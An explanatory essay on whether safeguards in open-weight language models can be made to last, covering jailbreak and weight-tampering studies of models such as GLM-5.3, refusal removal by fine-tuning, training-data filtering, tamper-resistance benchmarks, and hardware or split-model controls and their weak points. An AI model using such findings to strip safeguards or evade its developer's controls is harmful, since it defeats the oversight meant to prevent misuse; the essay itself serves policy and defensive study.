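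AISI had a similar experience with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. It was measuring their hacking skill, using 70 short tasks with five attempts at each and longer simulated attacks on computer networks, and the safeguards barely interfered. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions), but a little persistence overcame this. AISI wasn't testing the safeguards themselves, so this is an informal observation rather than a measured refusal rate. But AISI and CAISI then saw the same thing in Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations in their tests.

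Whether a model refuses harmful requests does not depend on whether its weights are public. A developer could release an open-weight model that refuses to write any exploit. Models run on a server can also be poorly guarded. Without a classifier, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 complied with an automated attacker on most of its hacking tasks.

Releasing a model's weights may give its developer a reason not to train it to refuse all exploit work. Anthropic can block exploits for the public and allow them for vetted security teams because it runs both services. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the same file for everyone, so training it to refuse all such work would frustrate honest testers and stop only the attackers who don't bother to change the weights.

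eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai said it had added safeguards to GLM-5.3 to reject malicious requests. Researchers at Anthropic tested the model a month after its weights came out. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models.

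That range covers three approaches, which Vonk sets out separately. The researchers ran each one 50 times in a simulated world. The 64% figure (32 of 50 runs) comes from prompting alone, with the model as Z.ai shipped it. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 76%. Claude refused when the researchers tried the same approach on it, so this part of the result is a weakness in GLM-5.3's training that Z.ai could in principle have fixed before release.

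Anthropic competes with Z.ai. It sells access to models that it doesn't let anyone download, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap alternative to them. Anthropic also designed the tests, and its researchers wrote that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards". That seems too strong for the model as shipped, which refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests in Anthropic's own tests. Vonk points out that Anthropic's complaint could be fair even if Z.ai did real safety work in its two weeks, because the refusals it built in turned out to be removable.

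### What happens when someone changes the weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can alter them so that the model largely stops refusing requests, and nobody has yet shown a way to make this impossible.

In Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3 complied in all 50 runs after the researchers changed its weights. It complied in 92% of runs under another approach, which left the weights unchanged but required a kind of control over the running model that Claude's API doesn't give customers. An outsider could not attempt either attack on Claude. When the researchers write that their attacks failed against Claude, they are counting these two along with the one that Claude resisted.

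The two attacks that nobody could attempt on Claude are the better evidence for the comparison with software licences. Whether Claude's refusal training is stronger than GLM-5.3's makes no difference against someone who wants to change the weights. Claude was protected from such changes because its weights were on Anthropic's servers.

The researchers also tested the altered model on a wider set of clearly harmful requests. According to Vonk, it refused between 2% and 12% of them, compared with over 90% before. The work took about 2,200 hours of graphics processor time and cost roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. That might deter a casual user, but it is a small expense for a criminal group.

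These figures come from one company's test of a competitor's model, but researchers with no such rivalry support the broader finding. In August 2026, the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reported a study that the university led with FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security. The team built a standard set of tests that simulates many kinds of tampering and applied it to 21 of the most popular open-weight language models. It was able to tamper with all of them despite their built-in protections. Saad Hossain, who led the study, said that present defences "don't yet appear strong enough to guarantee" that a published model stays safe when someone modifies it.

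Tampering succeeded in all 21 cases, which is striking, particularly since the models came from a range of developers who had presumably not all made the same mistake. But this doesn't show that the altered models were equally useful to a criminal, or that every developer's protections were equally easy to defeat.

Sirisha Rambhatla, a Waterloo professor on the team, said the weaknesses may not be unique to open models. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model through an API without releasing its weights, and Casper and colleagues note that several demonstrations of tampering used this route. These providers can inspect the customer's training material or stop offering the service, but Z.ai can't do either for a copy of GLM-5.3 on someone else's machine.

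The two government bodies agree with the general conclusion, though they have published less direct evidence for it. AISI describes refusal training as "often easily reversible" by someone with the weights. CAISI measured only what prompting can do and did not test altered copies of GLM-5.2, so it presents its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

People also remove safeguards outside laboratories. Vonk reports that altered versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release. Casper and colleagues refer to thousands of open-weight language models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. They also report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

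Such copies make the work of altering a model much less of a barrier, because only one person has to do it. Schneier argued that a skilled person can package a way of breaking copy protection for everyone else to use. Here the package is the altered model, and the next user needs no more skill than it takes to run the original.

Users can also lose the safeguards by accident. Casper and colleagues cite research in which harmless fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour in models that had been relatively safe. A company that trains a model on its own customer correspondence could unintentionally make it refuse less. Licence checks don't fail this way, since customising a program such as Windows doesn't disable its activation check.

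### Does the model still work afterwards?

Refusal depends on the same weights as everything else the model does, so removing it could have damaged the model's other abilities. If the damage were severe, refusal training would protect an open-weight model quite well, because anyone who removed the refusals would be left with a model not worth using.

Anthropic's altered GLM-5.3, the one case here with a published before-and-after comparison, showed no drop on science questions, while its refusal rate fell by around 80 percentage points or more. A plausible explanation is the order in which a model learns. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which they process enormous amounts of text. Developers usually train a model to refuse after that stage. Refusal training changes what the model does with its knowledge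 but seems to leave the knowledge in place.

Science questions are a limited test, however, because each one takes a single answer. An attack on real software can take hundreds of steps, and small losses add up over a long task. Suppose that altering a model caused it to make one additional mistake that ruins the task in every 1,000 steps. Its score on a quiz would drop by about a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little to notice. But its chance of getting through a 300-step task without such a mistake would be 0.999^300, or about 74%, so it would fail about a quarter of the tasks of that length that the original could complete.

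The 50 simulated attacks don't settle this either, because they measured whether the model complied with the request, not how well it could carry out an attack. Testing the same altered model against the original on long exploit-building tasks would settle it. Until someone publishes such a test, the safest reading is that removing refusals doesn't necessarily cause obvious damage, but may cause subtler damage.

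Even a loss of a quarter would not make refusal training an effective safeguard against determined people, because an attacker whose model fails can run it again. So refusal fails in much the same circumstances as a licence test, although it is built quite differently. It works on people who use the model unaltered, but anyone willing to alter the model, or to download someone else's altered copy, can remove most of its refusals.

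### Knowledge that the model never had

A developer can also remove material on a dangerous subject from the training data before pretraining. If this works, the finished model lacks the dangerous information, so a user who downloads the model can't get that information by removing its refusals. They would have to find suitable material and train the model on it.

Filtering the training data is the nearest thing in an open-weight model to withholding a resource. Maxis kept the code that was missing from players' copies of SimCity, and its servers could run it for paying customers. A developer that filters its training data, however, leaves the knowledge out of its own copy of the model too. Anthropic can lift its biology classifier for an approved laboratory, but this developer can't restore the missing knowledge for a trusted vaccine researcher by changing a setting. It would have to train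 the model further or offer a different one.

The evidence for filtering training data is encouraging for biology but inconsistent. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about topics relevant to biological weapons. One of these, which O'Brien led in 2025, used a filter that needed less than 1% as much computing as training but also removed many harmless documents. Another team found filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. It is hard to tell why the results differ, because developers often don't disclose how much data they removed.

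Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, conclude from the work so far that filtering lasts best when it removes an entire scientific or technical field. It works less well for narrow topics and does little to instil simple tamper-resistant tendencies, such as avoiding insults or refusing harmful requests. This fits the evidence on refusal training, since both suggest that a user can change a model's behaviour more easily than they can teach it a whole subject missing from its training data.

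A developer also cannot be sure that filtering a subject out of the training data keeps it out of the model. Filters miss some documents, and it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filters. Models can also combine information from several documents to work out facts that none of them states. A chemistry textbook, a safety manual and a patent might each pass the filter, but a capable model might still learn more from the three together than the developer intended.

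Cybersecurity is a harder case, because the knowledge needed to attack a program is largely the knowledge needed to defend it. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The company published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux operating system, when it announced the model. Leaving cybersecurity out of its training would have made GLM-5.3 much less useful to attackers, but also to the people who repair those projects.

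## Can a downloaded model be trained so that its safeguards stay?

A developer who wants to publish a model's weights needs safeguards that hold even though users can inspect and change everything in the file. Cryptographers studied a general form of this problem long before anyone published a large language model, asking how much a program's author can protect once a stranger has a complete copy. They proved that no single method can perfectly hide how every program works, and showed that software alone can't limit how many times someone runs a program.

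### Hiding how a program works

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it still does its job but its code is very hard to understand. Software companies have long used obfuscators to slow down rivals and pirates, without any guarantee of how long the protection will last. One possible guarantee is a "virtual black box", which means that the obfuscated code reveals nothing that a person couldn't also work out by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs. A downloaded program would then keep its secrets as well as one on a server. In 2001, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program.

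The proof uses two small programs and two secret strings of random binary digits, *a* and *b*. The first program, the lockbox, returns *b* if its input is *a* and only zeros otherwise. The second, the tester, takes a program as input, runs it on *a*, and outputs 1 if the result is *b* and 0 if it isn't. Someone with obfuscated copies of both can run the tester on the lockbox and get 1. If the lockbox were replaced with a dummy that always returns zeros, they would get 0. So they can tell a real lockbox from a dummy without understanding the code of either program.

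Now suppose both programs are on a server and the person can only send inputs. The lockbox and the dummy behave identically unless the input is *a*. If *a* has 128 binary digits, the chance of guessing it is 1 in 2^128. The tester doesn't help, because it outputs 1 only for a program that turns *a* into *b*, and the person has no such program to send. Having the code therefore reveals something that access to the server doesn't. More thorough scrambling wouldn't change this, since the attack only requires running the code. To finish the proof, Barak and colleagues combined the two programs into one.

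The paper describes its example as "somewhat contrived". The theorem rules out an obfuscator that works on every program, but some method might still hide a particular useful one. But restricting the obfuscator to simple programs doesn't avoid the problem, because under widely believed assumptions the theorem also covers shallow circuits whose parts switch on when enough of their inputs are on. These circuits are a rough mathematical model of a neural network.

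The theorem shows that some networks of this kind are impossible to obfuscate, but it leaves open whether language models are among them. It is also about keeping secrets, whereas developers of open-weight models publish the weights so that people can adapt them. The developers' problem is that users can change what the model does, and the theorem doesn't establish how difficult such changes must be.

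Barak and colleagues also suggested weaker goals that their proof does not rule out. One, now called indistinguishability obfuscation, requires that if two programs have the same size and always give the same outputs, nobody can tell which of them the obfuscated code came from. Since 2013, cryptographers have proposed ways to achieve this, and it has proved enough for many of the uses they originally wanted obfuscation for, such as turning a secret-key cipher into a public-key one. But it guarantees only that the obfuscated code reveals no more than any other program of that size and behaviour would, which may still be a lot. The known methods are also far too slow for a language model.

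### Limiting how often a program runs

Even if a model were perfectly hidden, users could try jailbreaks on their own machines as often as they liked, with nobody watching. A developer might try to prevent this with a counter that locks the model after ten harmful requests. But a user could save a copy of the file first and restore it after every lockout.

*One-Time Programs* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) makes the general argument that software alone can't limit how many times it is run, because anyone can copy it first and then run the copy. The paper's goal was a program that a customer could run once, on any input, and never again. Such a program could serve as an electronic coin that nobody can spend twice, for example.

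The solution in *One-Time Programs* adds small memory chips, each holding two keys, one for the digit 0 and one for the digit 1. A chip releases only the key the user asks for first. The software is scrambled so that running it on an input requires a key for each of the input's binary digits. A user can still copy the software, but lacks the keys needed to run it on a different input. A later blog post of the same name (2022) suggests that the need for special hardware is probably why nobody uses these programs, and describes an attempt to build them with hardware that phones and cloud services already have.

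Unlike the obfuscation theorem, the copying argument applies directly to neural networks, because a file of weights is as easy to copy as any other file. A safeguard in a downloaded model therefore can't rely on remembering earlier attempts. Repeated attempts still won't necessarily succeed, because a model that lacks some piece of knowledge won't reliably produce it even if it is run a million times.

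### Leaving the knowledge out

Filtering the training data is appealing because it comes closer to withholding a resource than refusal training does. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The models had the same design and trained on the same amount of text, about 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). One model trained on the full collection. For the others, the researchers removed documents about the biology most relevant to weapons.

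Their filter used less than 1% as much computing as the training because more than 90% of documents needed only a keyword search. Documents with at least two terms from a list, which included "pathogen", went to a small classifier that determined whether to keep them. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search flagged, about 8% of those in the main stage of training.

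The researchers measured what the models had learned with a public multiple-choice test on laboratory biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model can score 46% on this test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also wrote a version that didn't show the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

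The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text on the missing subjects, in 10,000 steps (a step is one small adjustment of the weights). The filtered models substantially resisted relearning the material throughout, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer had been enough to undo earlier defences, which developers add after a model has learned the material. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly weakened the main rival defence in the study.

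That rival, circuit breaking, trains a model so that its internal calculations become scrambled when it processes harmful material. It did better than filtering when a user supplied the missing information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. When they included the abstract with the question, the filtered models answered well, because they could still reason about a text on a subject that had been filtered out of their training data. Models with circuit breaking usually couldn't use the abstract. But when the researchers combined fine-tuning with supplied text, they defeated every defence they had tried, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

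How much this weakness matters depends on how hard the information is to find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find a paper with a search engine, its user can too, so the model may add little. But Casper and colleagues suggest that models, like human experts, may search better in a field they know, so a filtered model would make a poorer research assistant even with a search engine. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

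A company that serves a filtered model could make use of the same weakness. It could keep a library of sensitive papers on its server and let the model consult them only for trusted vaccine researchers, which would be much cheaper than training a second model for them. The library would then fully qualify as a withheld resource.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology, hoping that false beliefs would be harder to correct than gaps would be to fill. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the test. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology made the models better at guessing the answers.

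The researchers used small models, never trained them to hold a conversation, and stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the standard test. Filtering might work less well on a leading model, which has far more weights, is trained on far more text and can reason at length before it answers.

### The filter that made little difference

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss, released in August 2025, seems to suggest the opposite. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that the company reused filters from the earlier GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. They then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a served OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data hadn't been cut in this way. They expected o4-mini to know more biology, but after they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss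 did about as well as its general ability would predict.

Removing half of a collection at random is unlikely to eliminate a fact that appears in many documents. If a fact appears in ten documents, the chance that all ten disappear is 1 in 2^10, or about 0.1%, and on average five remain. A model trained on five descriptions of a procedure may learn it nearly as well as one trained on ten. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to remove every relevant document and accepted the loss of many harmless ones.

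The comparison was also less controlled, because gpt-oss and o4-mini differ in more than their biology data. So the result is good evidence that removing some of the training data on a subject achieves little, but weak evidence against removing all of it. Wallace and colleagues suggest a possible upside, that attackers might not gain much by training gpt-oss on extra biology text. They didn't test this, and they list restoring the filtered documents among the methods that might have made their altered model more capable.

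Filtering still has a better record than the alternatives. The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) with more than 100 contributors, calls it the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release.

### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. Specialised virology fits this description because the mutations that help a particular virus spread appear in a limited number of papers, most of which use recognisable technical terms. A model can draft a contract or explain photosynthesis without these papers, so removing them does little damage to its other abilities. Rudeness takes no specialised knowledge, which may be why filtering does little to prevent it.

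Hacking requires some specialised facts, but much of it is programming. To find a flaw, a model has to read code, work out how the code will handle an unexpected input, run a test and interpret the result. A programmer does the same when fixing a bug. If a model's developer removed every published exploit from the training data, the data could still contain millions of examples of people discovering why software fails.

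OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss support this. Wallace and colleagues gave the model extra training on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, and its scores hardly improved. Most of its remaining failures came from poor time management, trouble using tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon, which have little to do with security. If training on ordinary programming work fixes those problems, the model should also get better at hacking, even without training on more exploits.

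A developer can choose not to give a model the kind of dedicated practice at finding flaws that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3, and that would probably make some difference. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, note that strong coding ability is commercially valuable and can also be misused in cyberattacks. A filter thorough enough to make a model bad at hacking would probably remove much of what customers want from it.

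### Training the weights to resist change

If the knowledge has to stay in the model, the developer can try to make the model's good behaviour harder to undo. Researchers proposed many such methods in 2024. One of the best known, TAR, simulates the attack during training. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model to be harmful and measures how well the attack worked. The developer then adjusts the original so that the same attack would work less well, while also training it to stay good at ordinary tasks. After many rounds, harmful fine-tuning should no longer give an attacker a useful model.

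By 2025, tests by other researchers had made this look much less promising. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate, and because earlier tests had found that it often failed to withstand fine-tuning and made models less fluent. Related methods try to make a model "unlearn" a subject after training. The report by Bengio and colleagues cites research in which fewer than 100 training examples were enough to reverse unlearning.

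The results depend heavily on who runs the test. According to Casper and colleagues, developers of a defence often report that it resists thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but independent testers have found that defences resist several hundred steps at best. This gap can arise without dishonesty, because a defence trained against certain attacks can work well against those and still fail when someone changes the data or the speed of training. An attacker needs to find only one variation that the developers didn't anticipate.

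*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the Waterloo-led study that tampered successfully with 21 models, was designed to deal with this problem. It used nine kinds of tampering and searched for the most effective settings for each one on each model. It scored the results from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model answered harmful requests, and counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. The limit matters because careless tampering can ruin a model. When the researchers dropped it, one model's general score fell from 59% to 18%, and a model in that state would be of little use to a criminal even if it agreed to every request.

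Even with the limit, every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74. Five of the 21 were versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened. TAR helped the most, lowering the worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76. But before any tampering, the TAR version scored about 18% on general knowledge, compared with about 45% for the ordinary one, so few people would choose to download it. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

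Most of these models were small, with at most 8 billion weights. In a shorter trial, models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights were about as easy to alter as smaller versions, so greater size doesn't seem to protect a model. The study didn't test filtered models, so nobody has yet compared filtering and hardening under this full set of attacks.

Hardening did work against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful training data. After careful tuning, a defence called Booster cut one model's harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. That could help a company that fine-tunes a model on its own records and doesn't notice a few harmful documents among them. But in the same experiment, every hardened model scored at least 0.82 after a full-strength attack, so these defences offer little protection against someone deliberately removing the safeguards.

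### Raising the cost

Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. They think a practical defence can at most make harmful modification "sufficiently onerous". A defence can still be worth having if undoing it takes more resources than attackers are able or willing to use.

Computing is unlikely to be an attacker's main expense. The 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two advanced processors. If each processor rents for $3 an hour, that would cost about $100. Ten times as many steps would cost about $1,000, less than Anthropic spent removing the refusals from GLM-5.3.

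Filtering probably makes an attack harder mainly by forcing the attacker to find good training material. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 24,453 documents that other researchers had already collected. That set, related sets and their accompanying tests had cost more than $200,000 to create. The team estimates that a comparable collection of truly dangerous material could take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert effort. Casper and colleagues are less sure that data would be a serious obstacle, and no published experiment has settled the question. Removing refusals takes much less material, because the model doesn't have to learn any new science.

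Any such barrier would work much better against a lone amateur than against a government laboratory, which may already employ the experts it needs. It would also last only until somebody published a retrained copy, and people already publish copies of models with the refusals removed.

### Testing the altered model before release

A developer can't prevent people from modifying a downloaded model, but it can find out beforehand what a modified version could do. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argued that a rigorous assessment of open weights should include the changes a malicious group could feasibly make. Most developers had tested only the version they planned to release.

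OpenAI's researchers therefore attacked gpt-oss themselves. They imagined a skilled group that could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing. This brought its refusal rate close to zero and didn't have to lower its score on science questions. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology, using specialist data and web browsing, and in hacking, using the competition puzzles.

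Testing only the released version of a model can be misleading. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored higher than human experts. On most of the other biology tests, however, the altered version did worse than o3, a served model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The altered version also failed every simulated attack on a computer network unless the researchers gave it hints.

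OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was below the High level in both areas even after this training, and that other open-weight models already did nearly as well on most biology tests. These findings contributed to the company's decision to release the weights. OpenAI was judging its own product, although SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run some of the tests. The researchers acknowledge that better data or more elaborate tools might have produced a more dangerous model.

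Wallace and colleagues warn against judging a new model's risk only by comparing it with models that are already available. If each release is slightly more capable than the last, every developer can truthfully call the added risk small while the total risk keeps growing. They recommend also assessing each model's absolute level of danger.

Before releasing the larger gpt-oss model, OpenAI attacked it with the best adversarial fine-tuning methods it had in 2025. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. People were then downloading the larger gpt-oss model more than three million times a month, and anyone with a copy can attack it again using methods developed later.

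## Can hardware or a split model keep control on someone else's machine?

Software alone can't stop people from copying or altering a model on their own computers. But some chips can encrypt the data they are working on, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. A developer can use these chips to run a model in a customer's building without letting the customer copy or change its weights.

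Google sells Gemini this way to organisations that can't let their data leave the premises. A customer can own the machine while Google decides which software may run the model. SC Media lists several Singapore government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI among the early adopters. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) quotes the head of Samsung SDS, a South Korean company that uses it to predict when factory equipment will need maintenance.

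Anthropic has never published Claude's weights, but once it has delivered a version of Claude to US government networks, it can't change that version or switch it off. So you can't tell who controls a model just from where it runs.

### How encrypted weights run in a customer's building

Google Cloud's *How it works* describes a version of the Gemini product that stays connected to the internet. The customer buys a server of a type that Google has certified, with eight Nvidia graphics processors, and a Google technician visits to install the software. Systems of this kind differ in detail, but they usually get the weights running in five steps:

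1. The developer encrypts the weights and delivers the file, which is useless without the decryption key.
2. The customer's processor sets up a protected area, often called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts its memory. The customer's administrators can't read or change what is inside.
3. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software in the protected area and signs it with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. This signed statement is an attestation.
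4. The developer's server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of the software it has approved.
5. If both are correct, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected area can read. The protected area then decrypts the weights and runs the model. If either is wrong, the server doesn't send the key.

If a customer edits the software to save a copy of the decrypted weights, even a small edit changes the fingerprint, and the server withholds the key. The customer could delete the code that requests the key, but would then have only an encrypted file. By contrast, when Microsoft refused to activate Windows XP, the customer still had a complete copy of Windows on the disk.

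The developer can put a classifier in the protected area too. The classifier then runs on the customer's machine like any local check, but if the customer removes it, the fingerprint changes and the customer loses the key. The customer also can't fine-tune away the model's refusals unless the developer provides a way to fine-tune the model.

The server can withhold the key, but once the key is sent, both it and the decrypted weights are inside the customer's machine, and only the chip keeps the customer from reading them. Schneier argued in 2000 that there was no such thing as trusted software on someone else's computer, and chip makers have in effect been trying to build hardware that would make such software possible. Researchers have defeated some of these chip protections through physical access to the machine. Manufacturers such as Intel and AMD replied that the protections were not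 designed to stop physical attacks.

That answer is awkward for a product that sits in the customer's building. But Google knows who its customers are, and they have to give it the hardware's identification numbers before it will install anything. A bank with a contract and a reputation to protect is unlikely to take its server apart. The same chip would protect the weights much less if Google sent them, encrypted, to anyone who asked.

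### What the provider can refuse and what it can't see

Google's connected version keeps checking after the model has started. The customer's machine and Google exchange a regular signal, which the documentation calls a heartbeat. If the signal stops for more than 30 minutes, the protected areas shut down until the signal resumes. A customer who unplugged the network cable to escape a suspension would be able to keep using the model for about half an hour.

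This makes the service less reliable for honest customers. An internet connection that works 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year. The customer might never notice if that downtime came as hundreds of short interruptions, but in a single outage Gemini would be unavailable for more than eight hours, even though the model and the data were both in the building.

Google can also withhold new versions, but it gives up the access to customers' conversations that it has when it serves a model itself. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* promises that all customer data stays on the local network. According to The Paypers' *NVIDIA teams up with Google Cloud to bring AI reasoning to businesses*, Nvidia promises that outsiders can't view the user's prompts and that users can't tamper with the owner's model.

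The provider therefore can't search weeks of traffic for an attack split across many conversations, and may not notice an employee repeatedly trying jailbreaks. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the product includes tools for detecting harmful content, but described them as a way for businesses to enforce their policies, which is little help if the business itself is misusing the model.

Hardware could make up for some of this, because a counter of harmful requests could work in a protected area even though it fails in ordinary software. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a research system called Keyfort that stops users from returning a protected area to an earlier state and provides a trustworthy clock. Keyfort was tested by moving protected areas with up to 16 kilobytes of stored state between machines. That is tiny compared with a language model but more than enough for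 a counter.

Speed used to be a bigger obstacle to protected execution. Gomes cites 2025 tests in which graphics processors ran models about 12 times as fast, on average, as ordinary processors, while most protected areas were available only on ordinary processors. Gomes concludes that the method works for small models but not yet for leading ones. That conclusion already appears out of date, since SiliconANGLE reported when Google's product launched that its protection covered both kinds of processor.

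For customers who can't accept even a heartbeat, Google offers disconnected versions, including one from Cirrascale. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, said in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) that the model exists only in memory that empties when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the protections, he said, the machine turns itself off, records the violation and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.

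Driggers was selling the machine, so these claims need independent testing. Even if they are all true, Google can't refuse anything to a server that never contacts it. Google can still decline to supply the next version, which arrives over a brief private connection or on a replacement server. In the meantime, only a tamper test on the customer's own machine can stop the customer.

### Weights that work only with a key

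Encrypting a model's weights does little by itself to keep the developer in control. A customer who decrypts them on an ordinary computer can save the decrypted weights and never need the key again. To keep control, the developer has to keep the key from the customer even while the model is running, or build the lock into the weights.

DistilLock, another design that Gomes describes, does some of both. It lets customers train a small model on the answers of a company's large one without sending the company their data or seeing the large model's weights. It scrambles the large model so that an ordinary graphics processor can do most of the arithmetic without revealing the real weights. A protected area on the same machine handles only a light authorisation step. This is much faster than running everything in the protected area, and the model doesn't have to contact a server for each answer.

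The customer has all the scrambled weights, so the developer withholds only the secret used to scramble them. Someone without the secret could try to repair the weights with further training. The less useful structure the scrambling had left, the more training they would need, from perhaps a short period to about as much as a new model would take.

A password that the model learns to recognise would give much weaker protection. Suppose a developer trains a model to give poor answers about chemistry unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. The knowledge of chemistry is still in the weights, and only the model's behaviour depends on the phrase. The experiments on refusal training suggest that a little fine-tuning would usually change that behaviour. This kind of password is a local check, even though it looks like a withheld resource to someone who only types prompts.

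### Splitting the model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each passing its results to the next. A developer can distribute most of the layers and keep the rest on its server. The user's machine runs its layers, sends the intermediate numbers to the server and waits for the results. Collberg and colleagues proposed much the same division for Alice's software.

The missing layers stay on the provider's server, so the provider can refuse to run them for a suspended customer. The server would also receive the kind of intermediate numbers that Anthropic's probe checks for signs of misuse. The provider could therefore keep some of its screening, but the user would lose some privacy.

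Speed is a serious problem for a split model. A model normally has to finish each token before it can start the next, so every token requires at least one round trip to the server. If each trip takes 50 milliseconds, the network adds at least 50 seconds to a 1,000-token answer. A model that runs entirely on the server avoids these repeated trips because it can receive the prompt once and send back the whole answer.

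Long prompts add to the traffic. If a model represents each token with 8,192 numbers of two bytes each, a prompt of 10,000 tokens produces about 160 megabytes of intermediate results, while the text itself might take 50 kilobytes. The user also gets no answers when the connection fails, which removes one of the main reasons for running a model locally.

The layers kept on the server may be easier to relearn than a whole model. A chatbot's user sees only its words, but the user of a split model can record thousands of numbers sent to the server and thousands returned for every token, and could use these records to train substitute layers. If the developer withheld 4 layers out of 80, the substitutes would be about a twentieth of the model. Withholding more layers would make them harder to replace, but would also move more of the work to the server. Nobody has established how many would be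 enough for a leading model.

A design called TBNet limits what the user can record. It keeps the secret part of the model in a protected area on the user's machine. At each layer, the ordinary part passes its results to the protected part and gets nothing back. According to Gomes, TBNet needs up to 2.45 times less protected memory than running the whole model in the protected area. It also avoids the trips to a server, but it puts the secret layers back on the user's machine, where their secrecy depends on the chip.

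### Chips that need a licence

All of these designs protect a particular developer's model, whereas licensing the chip would affect any model that runs on it, including a copy of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. The best-known proposal, Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG), would put AI chips in a tamper-proof enclosure and add a security processor that could enforce rules about how people use the chips.

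One such rule could require an operating licence that expires. Gomes explains that a chip could check its licence without an internet connection, and that the owner could renew it periodically online or by physical delivery. If the licence ran out, the chip would slow down or stop.

This is another local check, built into hardware. It should be harder to get around than a product key, because the owner of a licensed chip would have to defeat the enclosure rather than just edit a program. The issuer can also withhold the next licence. With a 30-day licence, a user who lost permission could carry on for up to 30 days, compared with half an hour under Google's heartbeat. A shorter licence would give tighter control, but it would also make it more likely that a remote hospital lost the use of its computers because a renewal arrived late.

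Gomes would start with modest rules requiring chips to record very large training runs and tie the most capable models to approved machines. Chips would also check in at intervals, and those that missed a check-in would face restrictions rather than an immediate shutdown. However, Gomes points out that removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing, so a rule about very large training runs would miss it. A licence check alone also cannot show whether the model on a chip still refuses to write ransomware.

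Chips without these features will also stay in use for years. Gomes accepts this and compares the proposal to door locks, which are worth having although they don't prevent every burglary. The system could spread fairly quickly through new chips if manufacturers cooperated, because Nvidia designs most of the leading chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Deciding who issues the licences may be harder. FlexHEG would let anyone from the chip's owner to a group of countries set the rules, and an owner who sets the rules keeps full control of the chip.

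### Who can switch off a model on a government network?

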